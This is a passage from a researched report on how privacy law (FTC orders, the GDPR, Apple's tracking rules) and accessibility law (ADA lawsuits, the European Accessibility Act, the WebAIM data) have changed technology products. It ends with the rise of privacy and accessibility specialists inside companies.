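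If the system uses the questionnaire to classify a change as low-risk, it relies on answers from a team that wants to launch and may not recognise the danger. The developers of Facebook's News Feed, for example, could have honestly described it as a new layout. An audit could measure how often the system misses such risks by having privacy experts review a random sample of automatically approved changes without knowing the system's decision. Reviewing only flagged changes would leave out the risks that the system missed.

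## What privacy law and app stores changed, 2011 to 2026

Meta's duty to review new products came from a settlement with the FTC, which had been imposing privacy duties on companies in this way since 2011. The United States has no general privacy law for private companies, so the FTC relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. Under that power it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can negotiate an order that binds the company for years and seek a fine if the company breaks it.

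### Orders that required a privacy programme

After Google launched Buzz, the FTC accused the company of breaking its own privacy promises. The resulting order barred Google from misleading users about privacy, and required it to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and undergo independent privacy audits for 20 years. It was the first FTC settlement to require such a programme. Facebook accepted a similar order, made final in 2012, after the FTC accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it available to others.

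Google broke its order almost immediately. It had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies, but it bypassed the browser's block on those cookies. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle the charge.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that the outside checks were attestations, which rely on assertions by the company's managers, rather than formal audits. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* points out that this could be circular, because a company asserts that its privacy programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies the programme on that basis. The company also had a large say in how the assessor would judge it. According to Hoofnagle's article on the FTC's privacy assessments, many policymakers mistook them for formal audits, which let both the FTC and the companies present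 the assessments as effective.

Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through a personality quiz app, a leak that affected up to 87 million people. The assessment did not reveal the leak, and the public learned its full scale from journalists in 2018.

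In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The Department of Justice called it the largest civil penalty ever in an FTC case. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it let Facebook keep collecting data for advertising. Commissioner Noah Phillips replied that the FTC would have won less in court.

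The new 20-year order replaced the old one and was meant to fix the assessments. According to the FTC (2019), the agency can approve or remove the assessor, Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the assessor reports every quarter to a privacy committee of the company's board. The assessor must also gather evidence independently and may not rely mainly on what managers claim. Facebook must document any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users and report it within 30 days.

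Other companies now face similar terms. Newer data security orders require assessors to identify the evidence behind their conclusions so that the FTC can check it, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC summarizes 2019 changes to data security orders*. Corporate Compliance Insights' *You settled with FTC now comes consent decree* describes the independent assessments, done every two years, as the largest single cost of an order.

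Some evidence suggests that the stricter assessments find more problems. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken the 2019 order too, and said the outside assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in its privacy programme. Meta rejected the accusation. By contrast, PwC's reports before the Cambridge Analytica scandal had not told the regulator about problems.

The orders clearly changed documents and working processes. Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. It is much harder to show that its products collect less data as a result, because the orders mostly specify how Meta must make decisions and leave the decisions to Meta.

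### Articles 25 and 35 of the GDPR

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, applies to most organisations that handle personal data in the EU, including many based elsewhere. Article 25 has two main duties:

- By design: an organisation must take "appropriate" technical and organisational measures to put data protection principles into effect, both when it plans the processing and while it carries it out. It may take account of the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people.
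- By default: unless the user chooses otherwise, the organisation may process only the data it needs for each specific purpose. This covers how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. In particular, a user's data must not be open to an unlimited number of people unless the user makes them so.

A company that breaches Article 25 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, not directly on a firm that only sells it the software, although the software's design may determine what the buyer can do.

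Article 35 requires an impact assessment when a project is likely to create a high risk to people, such as large-scale use of health data or systematic monitoring of public places. Before starting, the organisation must describe the planned processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator. It does not have to publish the assessment, and it usually decides for itself whether the risk is high enough to require one.

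An impact assessment can achieve more when a customer with bargaining power commissions it than when the seller does it alone. In 2018 the Dutch government commissioned one on Microsoft Office, which its civil servants used. The assessors found that Office sent Microsoft detailed data about how people used the software, and that nobody could fully switch this off. Microsoft added controls and later extended new privacy terms to business customers around the world. As a customer, the government could threaten to buy something else.

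### Is Article 25 too vague to bind?

In *Data Protection by Design?* (2020), the law professor Ari Waldman argued that Article 25 was so vague that it was hard to tell what it required beyond the rest of the GDPR. An engineer who reads that measures must be "appropriate" learns little about what to build. The qualifications about cost and the state of the art also make it easy for a company to argue that it has done enough.

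Regulators have used the article all the same. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed more than 92 regulators' decisions, court rulings and guidelines in *Unlocking Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2023). They came from the UK and 16 countries of the European Economic Area. Some regulators found breaches of Article 25 before any leak or other harm had occurred, while others were reluctant to do so. They seldom discussed privacy-enhancing technologies. Four decisions show the kinds of fault they penalised:

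| Company and regulator | Fault | Fine for all breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Ireland, 2022 | Children's accounts were public by default | €405 million |
| Facebook, Ireland, 2022 | Tools for finding friends let outsiders match phone numbers to profiles in bulk | €265 million |
| Discord, France, 2022 | Closing the window left users connected to a voice chat | €800,000 |
| TikTok, Ireland, 2023 | Children's accounts were public by default | €345 million |

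In the Facebook case, the Irish regulator relied on Article 25 alone. If Article 25 only repeated other duties, the regulator would have had to find a breach of one of those. Facebook's tools for finding friends worked as intended for someone looking up a few people, but outsiders could submit huge numbers of phone numbers and record which profile belonged to each. A database with details of about 533 million people appeared online.

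The Discord case is smaller but closer to everyday design work. On Windows, clicking the "X" in the corner during a voice chat left the program running in the background, and the other people in the chat could still hear a user who would probably assume it had closed. Discord added a warning about this during the investigation. The French regulator also criticised the company for deciding that it did not need an impact assessment, and Discord then carried out two.

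So Waldman's objection was wrong as a prediction that companies could safely ignore the article, but it is stronger as a complaint about guidance. Three of the four faults in the table involve a default setting or something very similar, and a tester could find them by opening a new account or closing a window. The decisions give much less guidance on the broader duty of design, such as whether an advertising system should collect browsing histories at all.

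Fines also come late and are a poor measure of the GDPR's influence. TikTok made accounts private by default for users under 16 in January 2021, more than two years before its fine, and Instagram did so for new young users that July. Article 25 may have contributed to both changes, but it wasn't the only pressure on the companies. A British code on children's online privacy was about to take effect, and American politicians were pressing them about child safety.

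### What happened to firms, apps and users

Studies with a comparison group are better evidence because they give some idea of what would have happened without the law. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to measure how European firms' use of storage and computing changed after the GDPR, then subtracted the change at similar American firms.

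European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than expected from the comparison with similar American firms. Their storage could still have grown. If the American firms' storage had doubled from 100 units to 200, the European firms' storage would have reached about 148. The researchers estimated that firms behaved as if the GDPR had raised the cost of data by 20% on average.

This is a large change in how firms worked. It probably also reduced the risk to people, since a company can't leak data it never kept, but the researchers could not measure that. They saw how much data firms stored but could not tell which of it was personal. A firm that moved files to its own servers or to another provider could also appear to have cut its storage. On the other hand, some of the American firms had European customers and so had to follow the GDPR, which would make the measured difference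 too small.

The GDPR also had drawbacks for the app market. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 (*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, 2022). They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their economic model implied that in the long run people would use apps about a third less than without the law.

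Many of the apps that left had few users. The fall in new apps matters more to the researchers' argument, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. Here the law changed products by reducing their number, but that does not show whether the missing apps treated data worse than the ones that remained.

The comparison is also weaker than in the cloud study. The GDPR applied to any app offered to Europeans, so the whole store changed at once and the main comparison is before and after the law took effect. Google also tightened its own rules and removed low-quality apps during the same years. A sudden jump when the GDPR took effect points to the law, but it is hard to say how much of the fall by a third came from Google's clean-up.

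If apps had left because they could no longer track people, the remaining ones should have contained less tracking code. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) compared nearly two million Android apps, about half from before the law and half from 2020, and found little change in the presence of tracking by outside companies. This study also had no unaffected group, so it cannot rule out that tracking would have increased without the law. But its result makes it hard to argue that the GDPR removed much of the tracking that was already there.

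### Consent banners

Europeans encounter privacy law mostly through cookie consent banners. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for most tracking cookies, and the newer GDPR sets the conditions for valid consent. Users must take a clear action, so a site cannot treat silence or a pre-ticked box as agreement.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent banners on 680 of the 10,000 most popular British websites, all of which used one of the five leading suppliers of consent software. Only 11.8% of the sites met the paper's three minimum conditions: the user had to agree explicitly, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting it, and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

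The researchers then tested whether the banner's design affected consent. Forty people browsed the web with a program that showed them different versions of a banner. When the first screen had no button to reject tracking, consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Forty volunteers cannot represent all internet users, but each saw several designs, so the result doesn't depend on comparing different groups of people.

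The banners are new features, but most of those in the study were closer to decoupling than to compliance. A company could show that it asked for consent while making refusal tedious.

Some people did use the chance to refuse. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied a company that tracked visitors to online travel sites, and compared sites covered by the GDPR with similar sites elsewhere. The number of consumers the company could observe on the covered sites fell by about 12.5%. Of the GDPR studies described here, this one comes nearest to a result for the people affected, but it shows only that one company could observe fewer of them, not whether they were better off.

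Regulators had more effect on cookie banners when they named a specific fault. In January 2022, the French regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took several clicks and accepting them took one. It gave the companies three months to make refusing as easy as accepting. That April, Google began adding a "reject all" button in Europe. The regulator was enforcing French cookie law, but the same lesson applies to Article 25, which requires "appropriate measures". Counting clicks can settle whether a company has complied, while that wording alone would leave the question open to argument.

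### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. As of early December 2026, the changes are still proposals. The governments of the member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, which it expected to reach in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). That date may slip, because a split in the largest party group has since paused Parliament's talks, according to the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments on privacy tabled by members of Parliament (*Ranking*, 2026).

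The most disputed proposal was the Commission's change to the definition of personal data. Under it, data would not automatically count as personal for every organisation just because someone could use them to identify a person. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would greatly narrow the law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. They also support letting companies use sensitive data to develop AI systems, with safeguards that, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), were added to the original proposal.

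The EU's Digital Omnibus proposals would make impact assessments more uniform. Each country's regulator now keeps its own list of projects that need one. Under the proposals, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the regulators together, would write EU-wide lists of projects that do and do not need an assessment, along with a common template and method (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). The regulators support the idea. Their main reservation, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, is that the Commission could alter the lists and the template afterwards. A common list would make it harder for a company to avoid an assessment by calling its own project low-risk.

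The Commission also tried to revive something like Do Not Track. People would have set their choice about tracking once, for example in the browser, and websites would have been legally required to respect it, unlike the original signal. Germany and France warned of harm to European businesses, and the governments rejected the plan. They prefer to lengthen the list of cookies that need no consent, which would remove some banners but could make some tracking easier. Rudl notes that the rejected plan was the only part of the package that civil society groups had welcomed.

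A coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, academics and companies repeated its opposition to the package on 19 November. In its statement, published in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), the coalition argues that the changes would weaken fundamental rights and create more legal uncertainty, the problem the Commission set out to solve.

### Apple's rules for apps

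Apple can change what apps do much faster than a legislature can. Until recently every iPhone app had to come through its App Store, and most still do, so a developer who wants to reach iPhone users has to accept Apple's conditions. In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires an app to show a prompt before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. Apple wrote most of the prompt, which offers the options "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow".

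The operating system enforces one part of the rule, and the rest depends on trust. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a long code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. If the user refuses tracking, the operating system gives the app a string of zeros instead. Apple also forbids developers from recognising the phone by other means, but no setting in the phone can fully enforce that. An app may have good reasons to read the phone's model, language, time zone and software version, and a company can often tell one phone from another by combining enough of these details, a technique called fingerprinting.

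*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from the British App Store, one from before Apple's new rules and one from after. Under the new rules, apps could no longer obtain the advertising identifier without permission. But the newer versions contained about as much tracking code as the old ones, and many apps still sent out details that could be used for fingerprinting. In nine apps, the researchers found a server computing a shared identifier from such details, which Apple's rules prohibit. They recorded what each app sent when it first opened, so they probably missed some tracking that began later.

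In February 2022 Meta told investors that Apple's change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion. There is some evidence that the change benefited users. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) compared American postcode areas with different shares of iPhone users, before and after the change. A 10% higher share of iPhone users was associated with a fall of about 3% in complaints of financial fraud. Areas with many iPhones tend to be richer, so the estimate holds only if fraud there did not change for other reasons. Still, few studies of privacy measures try to count harm to people.

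### Privacy labels

Apple's other measure, introduced in December 2020, was a label on each app's page in the store. It groups the data the app collects under headings such as "Data Used to Track You" and "Data Linked to You". The developer supplies this information, and Apple publishes it with a note that Apple has not verified it.

The labels had the same weakness as accessibility forms completed by vendors. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) ran 1,687 apps from the German App Store on test phones loaded with known data, and recorded what the apps sent. At least 276, or 16%, sent data that their labels did not declare. The testers opened each app but did not interact with it, so the true share is probably higher. Kollnig and his co-authors examined apps labelled as collecting no data. About 80% contained at least one tracking library, and roughly two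 thirds contacted a known tracking company when first opened.

Many of the errors were probably honest mistakes. Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 iPhone developers for *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* and found that developers misunderstood Apple's terms and often didn't know what data the advertising or analytics code in their apps collected. Some declared more than they needed to. Apple has since required suppliers of common outside code to include a file listing what data the code collects, which makes it easier for developers to fill in the labels correctly. Checking whether the file is accurate would still require an independent test of the app's traffic.

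### The objection from competition law

Apple sells advertising in its own App Store, so it competes with some of the companies its tracking rule restricts. The rule defines tracking as linking data from different companies, so a company that owns many popular services, as Apple does, can combine data from all of them without showing the prompt.

In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million for the way it had applied App Tracking Transparency to other companies between 2021 and 2023, though the authority did not object to the policy's goal. Apple's prompt did not satisfy European privacy law, so many developers also had to show their own consent screen. Users who agreed to tracking therefore had to do so twice, while a single refusal was enough to block it. This burdened small publishers most, since they depend on advertising and have little data of their own. Italy's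 competition authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple about €98 million. Germany's competition authority had also objected that the rules were stricter for other companies than for Apple.

Apple replied that the prompt gives users a simple choice, that it holds itself to a higher standard than it asks of others, and that advertisers had lobbied against the feature. The first point has merit, because a short question from the operating system is much easier to answer than most of the banners Nouwens and colleagues examined. But Apple could address the regulators' complaint without weakening the protection. It could accept one consent screen that satisfies both its own rules and European law, and show an equally plain one for its own advertising.

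## What accessibility law changed, 2006 to 2026

Most of the privacy rules described above came from regulators or Apple. In the United States, accessibility law has reached private companies mainly through lawsuits by disabled people. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) lets individuals sue businesses, but it does not mention websites.

### Suing over a website

In 2006 the National Federation of the Blind and a blind student, Bruce Sexton, sued the retailer Target. Many images on its website had no alt text, and shoppers needed a mouse to complete a purchase. Target argued that the ADA covered only physical places. A federal judge in California ruled that the ADA covers a shop's services, not only those offered inside the shop, and let the case proceed over the parts of the website that affected people's use of the shops. Target settled in 2008, setting up a $6 million fund for blind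 Californians who had tried to use the site. It also agreed to fix the site and let the Federation monitor it for three years.

*Robles v. Domino's* dealt with a different defence. Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued in 2016 because he could not order a pizza with his screen reader. Domino's replied that the government had never issued technical rules for websites, so the company could not know what the law required. A trial judge agreed, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2019. It held that the ADA's general duty was clear enough, and that a court could still order a company to follow WCAG as a remedy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2021 the trial judge ordered Domino's to make its website comply with WCAG 2.0 and pay Robles $4,000. The judge rejected the company's telephone line as a substitute because Robles had twice waited on hold for at least 45 minutes.

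Federal lawsuits over website accessibility rose from 814 in 2017 to a peak of 3,255 in 2022, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. They fell to 2,452 in 2024 and rose again to 3,117 in 2025. These counts exclude suits in state courts and the many disputes that end after a lawyer's letter.

Under the ADA, a customer who sues a private business can win an order to repair the site and payment of legal fees, but no damages. Some state laws also allow damages, such as the $4,000 minimum that Robles received under California law. Settling often costs a business much less than fighting the case or rebuilding the site. A few law firms file large numbers of nearly identical complaints, and critics say many of these cases end in a payment and no changes to the site.

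Settlements are usually confidential, so nobody knows how often this happens. UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, found that about 40% of the federal suits in 2024 were against companies that had been sued before. That fits the critics' account, although some of the later suits may have concerned a different website or a new fault.

The best argument for private suits is that the law would hardly have been enforced without them. The Department of Justice still has no technical rule for private companies' websites. Some suits also led to large changes that anyone could check. In 2012 Netflix settled a case with the National Association of the Deaf by agreeing to caption its whole streaming library within two years. The Netflix and Target settlements both required specific repairs, and each case was brought by an organisation with a lasting interest in the result. A quick private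 settlement with one customer often has neither feature, so the number of suits is a poor measure of how much they improve websites.

### A million home pages

Even 3,000 suits a year reach only a tiny share of websites. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, runs its automated checker every year on the home pages of the million most popular sites. The share with detected WCAG failures fell from 97.8% in 2019 to 94.8% in 2025, then rose to 95.9% in 2026, according to figures collected by Ott (2026). The true failure rate is higher because the checker misses many faults.

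The average number of errors per page also rose, from 51 to 56.1. WebAIM's *Tolerating inaccessibility* (2026) concludes that the web is less accessible than it was a year earlier. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) calls this a clear reversal after six years of steady improvement. But the 2026 figures are almost the same as those for 2024, so an equally reasonable interpretation is that 2025 was an unusually good year.

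Pages have also become more complex. The average page has 1,437 elements (items in its code, such as headings, links and images), according to Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (2026). That is 14% more than WebAIM's own figure for 2025 and 22.5% more than in 2024, although Priority Pixels gives 22.5% as the one-year rise.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
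|---|---|---|---|
| Home pages with detected failures | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Errors per page | 56.8 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Elements per page | 1,173 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| Errors per 100 elements | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The last row suggests that developers now make slightly fewer mistakes for each element they add, but they add so many that visitors still meet more faults. WebAIM (2025) warns against relying on this measure, because much of the added code consists of invisible containers that lower the error rate without removing any errors. A blind customer is no better off when a page gains 180 working elements and five faulty ones. The average also hides a growing divide, since the same report found that over several years the better pages had improved while the worst had deteriorated.

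### Why .gov pages do better

In 2025, American government home pages on .gov addresses averaged 19.6 accessibility errors, while shopping home pages averaged 71.2. Government bodies have had legal duties for longer, and federal agencies must follow a technical standard. The law may explain the difference, but these averages alone don't show that it does.

However, the two groups differ in many other ways. A shop's home page tends to have rotating banners, dozens of product photos and code from advertising companies, all of which can cause errors. Pages that used the advertising firm Criteo averaged 80.7 errors, and those built with Magento, a common system for online shops, averaged 85.4. Errors also varied by language, with English pages averaging 39.8 and Russian pages 84.6. Some groups with no special legal duty also did well. Pages with addresses ending in .io, which are popular with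 technology companies, averaged 31.8.

Pages that WebAIM classified by subject as "government" averaged 37.2 errors, nearly twice the figure for .gov. That category includes sites outside the United States, so being a government site doesn't by itself explain the low .gov figure. American law may explain part of it, but so may the English language, larger budgets or shared design tools.

Such comparisons can easily mislead. In the same data, sites that used OneTrust, a common tool for managing cookie consent, averaged 36.8 errors, while those with one brand of fingerprinting code averaged 119.3. Cookie banners don't fix alt text, so it is more likely that some organisations are more careful in general, or that sites full of tracking code are also full of advertisements.

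Shopping is also the sector that American plaintiffs sue most often, yet it still ranked last for accessibility. Shopping pages again averaged about 71 errors in 2026 (Retail Focus, 2026), while the overall average rose by five. Legal pressure may have stopped shopping pages from getting worse, or they may have already reached the error level that other pages were rising towards. To tell which, a researcher would need to compare similar shops over time, some with a new legal duty and some without.

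### Testing the same site twice

British monitoring comes closer to showing cause because it follows the same sites before and after an intervention. Regulations from 2018 require public bodies to meet WCAG at level AA and to publish a statement about their site's accessibility. The Government Digital Service, whose test page of planted barriers appeared earlier, checks a sample of sites in four steps:

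1. It tests several pages of a site with an automated checker and some manual checks, such as whether the keyboard works.
2. It sends the owner a list of the faults.
3. It gives the owner 12 weeks to repair them.
4. It tests the site again, and can pass unresolved cases to the equality regulator, which has legal powers.

In its first report, from 2021, the service found problems on nearly every site. By the second test, the owners of about six in ten had fixed the faults or planned to fix them soon. Faults in a website's code rarely disappear by themselves in 12 weeks, so the letter probably prompted most of the repairs. But the figure includes plans as well as repairs, and an owner might fix the listed faults on the tested pages and leave the same faults elsewhere.

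American federal agencies have had enforceable accessibility standards since 2001, but for years hardly anyone outside them could tell how well they complied. The law requires the Department of Justice to report on compliance every two years, but it published nothing between 2012 and 2023. Congress then ordered a yearly assessment. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, carries it out by sending a detailed questionnaire to about 250 federal bodies.

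The first assessment, in 2023, found that fewer than 30% of the government's most viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the standard. Agencies also scored better on their accessibility programmes than on the results of those programmes, a pattern consistent with decoupling. The agencies tested their own material, so the real results may be worse. The low conformance rate is compatible with WebAIM's low error counts for .gov, because a page with only two faults still does not conform. After more than two decades, the binding standard may have made federal pages better than most, but many still do not meet it.

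### The American rule for states and cities

State and local governments had only the ADA's general duty until April 2024, when the Department of Justice adopted WCAG 2.1 AA as a binding standard for their websites and mobile apps. The rule covers online services such as a city's parking payments and a public university's course materials, including those that contractors provide. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply, and smaller ones had another year. The Department had first proposed such a rule in 2010, dropped it in 2017 and returned to it in 2023.

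Four days before the first deadline, it postponed both by a year. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) sets the new dates at 26 April 2027 for larger governments and 26 April 2028 for the rest. It gives several reasons:

- Many public bodies lack the staff and money. Associations of schools and universities had asked for more time, and one warned that a rush would lead to box-ticking.
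- Technology has not advanced as the Department expected. Generative AI cannot yet reliably repair old material in bulk, and scientific and mathematical content is especially difficult.
- Any affected person can sue under this part of the ADA, so the Department could not protect governments by promising not to enforce the rule itself.
- The rule refers to a fixed version of WCAG from 2018, but that document links to explanatory pages that W3C can change at any time. In the Department's view these pages alter what the rule requires.

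The last reason is weak, because conformance depends only on the success criteria, which have not changed since 2018. The staff shortage is much more believable. A small school district may have thousands of old PDFs and nobody who knows how to repair them.

The National Federation of the Blind objected to the delay, saying the rule was already a compromise after 14 years of consultation. Other accessibility groups said a delay would penalise the institutions that had prepared. The Department replied that time spent writing a rule does not help a government to meet it, and that nobody who had complied would lose anything. But a university that paid for repairs on time has spent money that a university that waited could keep for another year, and both have learned that a deadline can move at the last moment.

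The Department expects the work to cost $16.9 billion in the first year and about $2 billion in each later year, and it estimates that the delay will save $2.8 billion over ten years. About $1 billion of this comes from paying the first-year cost a year later. The other $1.7 billion comes from one fewer year of upkeep within the ten years, which governments avoid only because they will go a year without accessible sites to maintain.

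The Department did not put a value on what disabled people lose during that year. It accepts that some will have to ask for an accessible copy of a document and wait. In its analysis of the later dates, done for the 2024 rule, it estimated that benefits would average $4.5 billion a year and costs $3.2 billion. The general duty under the ADA applies in the meantime, but the Department has said it may also reconsider what the rule requires.

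### The European Accessibility Act

The EU regulated private companies directly through the European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive that each member state had to turn into national law. The act has applied since 28 June 2025 and covers everyday products and services such as smartphones, banking, e-books and online shops. Service companies with fewer than ten employees and a turnover of at most €2 million are exempt. Deboisière (2026) observes in *Accessibilité numérique* that the act makes accessibility a condition of being on the market, which officials inspect in the same way as labels and prices.

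The European Accessibility Act describes what users must be able to do and leaves the technical detail to the European standard EN 301 549, which incorporates WCAG. Once the EU lists a version of that standard in its official journal, a company that follows that version is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A new version written for the Act came out in September 2026, more than a year after the Act's duties began, and the EU planned to list it on 30 November.

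Disabled people's organisations brought the first court cases. In July 2025 two French associations, apiDV and Droit Pluriel, sent formal notices to the supermarket chains Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard after blind and partially sighted testers found serious barriers on the companies' sites. The associations went to court that November, using a procedure for urgent cases.

### Auchan and Carrefour

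The court in Lille dismissed the Auchan case on 5 May 2026 because the subsidiary that ran the online shop was too small. A French law from 2005 applies only to companies with a turnover of at least €250 million, and the court used that threshold instead of the much lower one in the Act. The subsidiary's turnover was €144 million in 2024. According to Silktide (2026), a company that sells accessibility software, the court called the site's accessibility "fairly low", and the associations' audit had found major failures in 13 of the 19 sections it examined.

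If that reading is right, France has exempted every company between the two thresholds from a European duty. The associations appealed to the court in Douai two days later. They have a good argument. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Understanding French website accessibility laws* (2026) explains that national courts must interpret national law in line with EU directives as far as possible. But a judge may decide that the French text is too clear to reinterpret.

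Carrefour was too large to use the same defence. It argued that it already met about 71% of the criteria in France's accessibility standard, which is based on WCAG, and that a site that changes every day can hardly be perfect. On 4 June 2026 the court in Caen rejected this argument, ruling that the site "cannot just be somewhat accessible, it must be totally accessible" (as translated in Luken, 2026, *France’s major court decision supporting digital accessibility under the EAA*). The court gave Carrefour six months to make its shopping site and app accessible, with a penalty of €500 for each day after that, and ordered it to pay the associations €10,000 in damages.

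The ruling makes it risky to use a compliance percentage as a defence. Such percentages were already hard to interpret, because French companies publish both the share of criteria that a site meets and an average across the tested pages, which is usually higher. Picard's site scored 41% on the first and 57% on the second.

Total accessibility is difficult to verify. Experienced evaluators often disagree about WCAG criteria, so an audit in December might not settle whether Carrefour has complied. The company's own score also counted against it in court, which gives other companies a reason to test less thoroughly or to publish flattering results. An order that listed particular tasks, such as using a screen reader to find and pay for a product, would have been easier to check, though it would have covered less.

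The six months ended on 4 December 2026 if counted from the ruling, or slightly later if counted from when the order was formally delivered. It is too early to know whether Carrefour met the deadline, which was close to its own target of full compliance by the end of the year. Silktide reported that, after the ruling, the company reserved the right to appeal. The enforcement list on LFLegal, an American disability rights lawyer's website, includes an appeal only in the Auchan case. A court hearing for E.Leclerc was set for 22 September.

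The penalty would come to €182,500 over a full year, which is very small for a company with worldwide sales of roughly €90 billion. Bad publicity and the prospect of further cases probably matter more to Carrefour.

### Inspectors who would rather not fine

Most national authorities have begun with advice and inspections. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a two-stage procedure in force in Italy since May 2026. A company first gets a deadline for repairs and faces formal sanctions only if the problems persist. The Dutch authority let companies report their own shortcomings until October 2025, then started its first audits, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EAA takes shape* (2026). The French consumer authority is now checking shopping sites and expects its first results in early 2027.

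Sweden has been among the more active countries in enforcing accessibility law. By March 2026 its regulator was examining 39 shopping sites, but a study for the Swedish law had found that it would affect more than 7,700 e-commerce businesses, so a company could reasonably expect to go years without hearing from an inspector.

In notes from the Nordic Accessibility Community Group (2026), where specialists exchange news, members reported that one European bank had assessed the risk and decided to accept fines instead of doing the work. Other firms, they said, preferred to spend the time on features that bring in more revenue, and neither Denmark nor Finland wanted to be the first to impose a fine. The Act excuses a company from requirements that would be a disproportionate burden, and according to members, the Danish authority had said it would not ask for evidence of this. These accounts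 are second-hand and the bank is unnamed, but they fit what one would expect when a duty is broad and the chance of a penalty is low.

Inspections can have an effect even without fines. In September 2026 the Finnish regulator examined a shop that relied on an overlay, found barriers that the overlay could not fix, and told the shop that it remained responsible. In Sweden, several accessibility consultancies cut staff during the Act's first year because customers were waiting to see the results of the monitoring. By October their business was slowly picking up, and they thought this was largely because companies were receiving the regulator's reports.

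## Privacy and accessibility specialists inside companies, 1999 to 2026

The Swedish consultancies advise companies from outside. Large companies also employ their own privacy and accessibility specialists, whose job is to turn laws and standards into changes to products. These jobs were rare in 1999, but thousands of people now hold them. Researchers disagree about how much these specialists affect what engineers build.

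### How the jobs appeared

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of privacy at seven American companies. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) reports that few of the companies gave privacy any attention and none devoted significant resources to it.

The title of chief privacy officer dates from 1999, when AllAdvantage, a company that paid people to view advertisements while they browsed the web, gave it to the lawyer Ray Everett-Church. IBM appointed Harriet Pearson to the same post a year later. According to the training company TeachPrivacy, the profession began with a handful of such officers. In 2000 some of them formed what became the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which began certifying people in 2004. Germany's data protection law of 1977 had already required many companies to appoint a data protection officer, and the GDPR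 later extended a version of that duty across the EU.

Chief privacy officers set policy but do not design software. As late as 2010, the researcher Stuart Shapiro wrote that there "doesn't yet appear to be such a thing as a privacy engineer" (quoted in Samarin, Narla and colleagues, *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession*, 2025). Carnegie Mellon University opened a master's programme in privacy engineering in 2013, and that year two of its professors, Lorrie Cranor and Norman Sadeh, wrote that companies were struggling to fill privacy engineering jobs.

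Accessibility followed a similar path. IBM named Frances West its first chief accessibility officer in 2014, and Microsoft gave Jenny Lay-Flurrie the same title in 2016. The International Association of Accessibility Professionals started in 2014 and held its first certification exams in 2016. Moharana and colleagues report that the association had issued more than 8,500 certifications by 2025.

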